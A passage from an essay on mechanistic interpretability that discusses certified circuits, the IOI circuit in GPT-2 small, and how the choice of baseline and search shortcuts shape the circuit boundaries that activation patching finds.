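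A larger sample helps with edges that score close to the cut-off but not exactly on it, unless the task mixes several mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance* reports that different templates for the same task activate different circuits, so a circuit averaged over all the templates may not describe how the model handles any one of them well.

*Certified Circuits* leaves out unstable units. In its main vision experiments, it runs the search on 1,000 random subsamples, dropping each example from a subsample with 60% probability, and keeps a unit if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits. If someone adds an example to the dataset, 60% of subsamples will drop it, and the search will run on only original data in those cases. The addition can therefore change at most 40% of the circuits, so the unit still appears in more than 55%, which is still a majority. Two additions could change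 up to 64%, so the guarantee covers only one edit. Larger datasets allow higher deletion rates and guarantees for up to 59 edits.

*Certified Circuits* states a slightly stronger theorem than this, that the unit would be certified again on the edited dataset, which would take another 95% majority. But a search might include a unit unless one particular image is present. The unit could then get every vote before that image is added and 60% afterwards, which is still a majority but too small for certification.

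On IOI, the certified circuits in GPT-2 small kept 13% of the edges and the ordinary ones 30%, and both always chose the right name. The results for image networks are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong is also not a faithful account of the network. The vision test sets every channel outside the circuit to zero, so the certificate covers changes to the data but not to the baseline.

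### Shortcuts and definitions

Critics can reasonably say that these methods tacitly assume the boundary they are meant to discover. We can test this criticism by asking which choices would remain if computing power were unlimited.

| Choice | With unlimited computing power |
|---|---|
| Order in which a greedy search tries the units | Unnecessary, because we could test every set |
| Gradients in place of patches | Unnecessary, because we could run every patch |
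| Testing one unit at a time, in one direction | Unnecessary, because we could try every mixture of clean and corrupted units |
| A sample of prompts from fixed templates | Unnecessary, because we could run them all |
| Which prompts belong to the task | Still necessary |
| Baseline | Still necessary |
| Metric and tolerance | Still necessary |
| What to prefer among the sets that pass | Still necessary |

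The criticism is fair for the first three. If greedy search keeps A and drops B only because it tried B first, the boundary between them comes from the search program rather than the network. Presenting that boundary as a discovery is a mistake, and a better search could correct it.

Even an exact solver, which would need none of these shortcuts, would need a baseline. The patching problem that Adolfi and colleagues proved NP-hard includes the second input in its statement. Hadad and colleagues define a faithful circuit only relative to a fixed list of activations for the units outside it. Their certified patching replaces the list with a region of possible activations, but someone still has to choose the region. Without a baseline, the solver could not calculate what a circuit outputs, so no right answer exists independently of the baseline.

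### When declaring the baseline is enough

A defender of patching can therefore say that a baseline specifies a contrast. "Why Rome rather than Paris?" and "Why Rome rather than Roma?" are different questions about the same output, so getting different answers doesn't count against patching. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between these prompts finds units that distinguish the two leaders but misses any that register that the answer is a country. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task and the ablation method can't be separated. In their view, someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name should use zeros, while someone who takes that decision for granted should use means.

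This is a good defence of a carefully stated result, but people often drop the contrast when they repeat the claim. "These 26 heads account for the choice between two names, given sentences of this form" becomes "the IOI circuit", and researchers then compare it with circuits found by asking other questions. Conmy and colleagues' comparison on the compiled networks went wrong in this way even though both baselines had been stated.

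The defence also assumes that the baseline represents an alternative that could have happened. Zeros and random noise often don't, and neither did the activation of 5 in the example. Activations from a real prompt are safer, but a patched run still mixes two prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context. The network may then respond to the mismatch, and we learn little about either prompt from the effect. The book recommends control experiments that patch unrelated states, which would show how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone.

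Even a well-chosen contrast doesn't always determine one boundary. If either A or B is enough to produce "Rome" rather than "Paris", then {A} and {B} are both correct answers to the same question. To settle on one boundary, the researcher has to add a requirement that the choice of baseline doesn't supply, such as including every backup.

Finally, a researcher may choose a baseline after seeing the scores. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by patching nodes or edges, using mean activations or activations from single sentences, and patching all positions or only those in the circuit. These choices give eight scores for one circuit, and a researcher who reports only the best one hasn't given readers a fair test, even if the baseline is stated.
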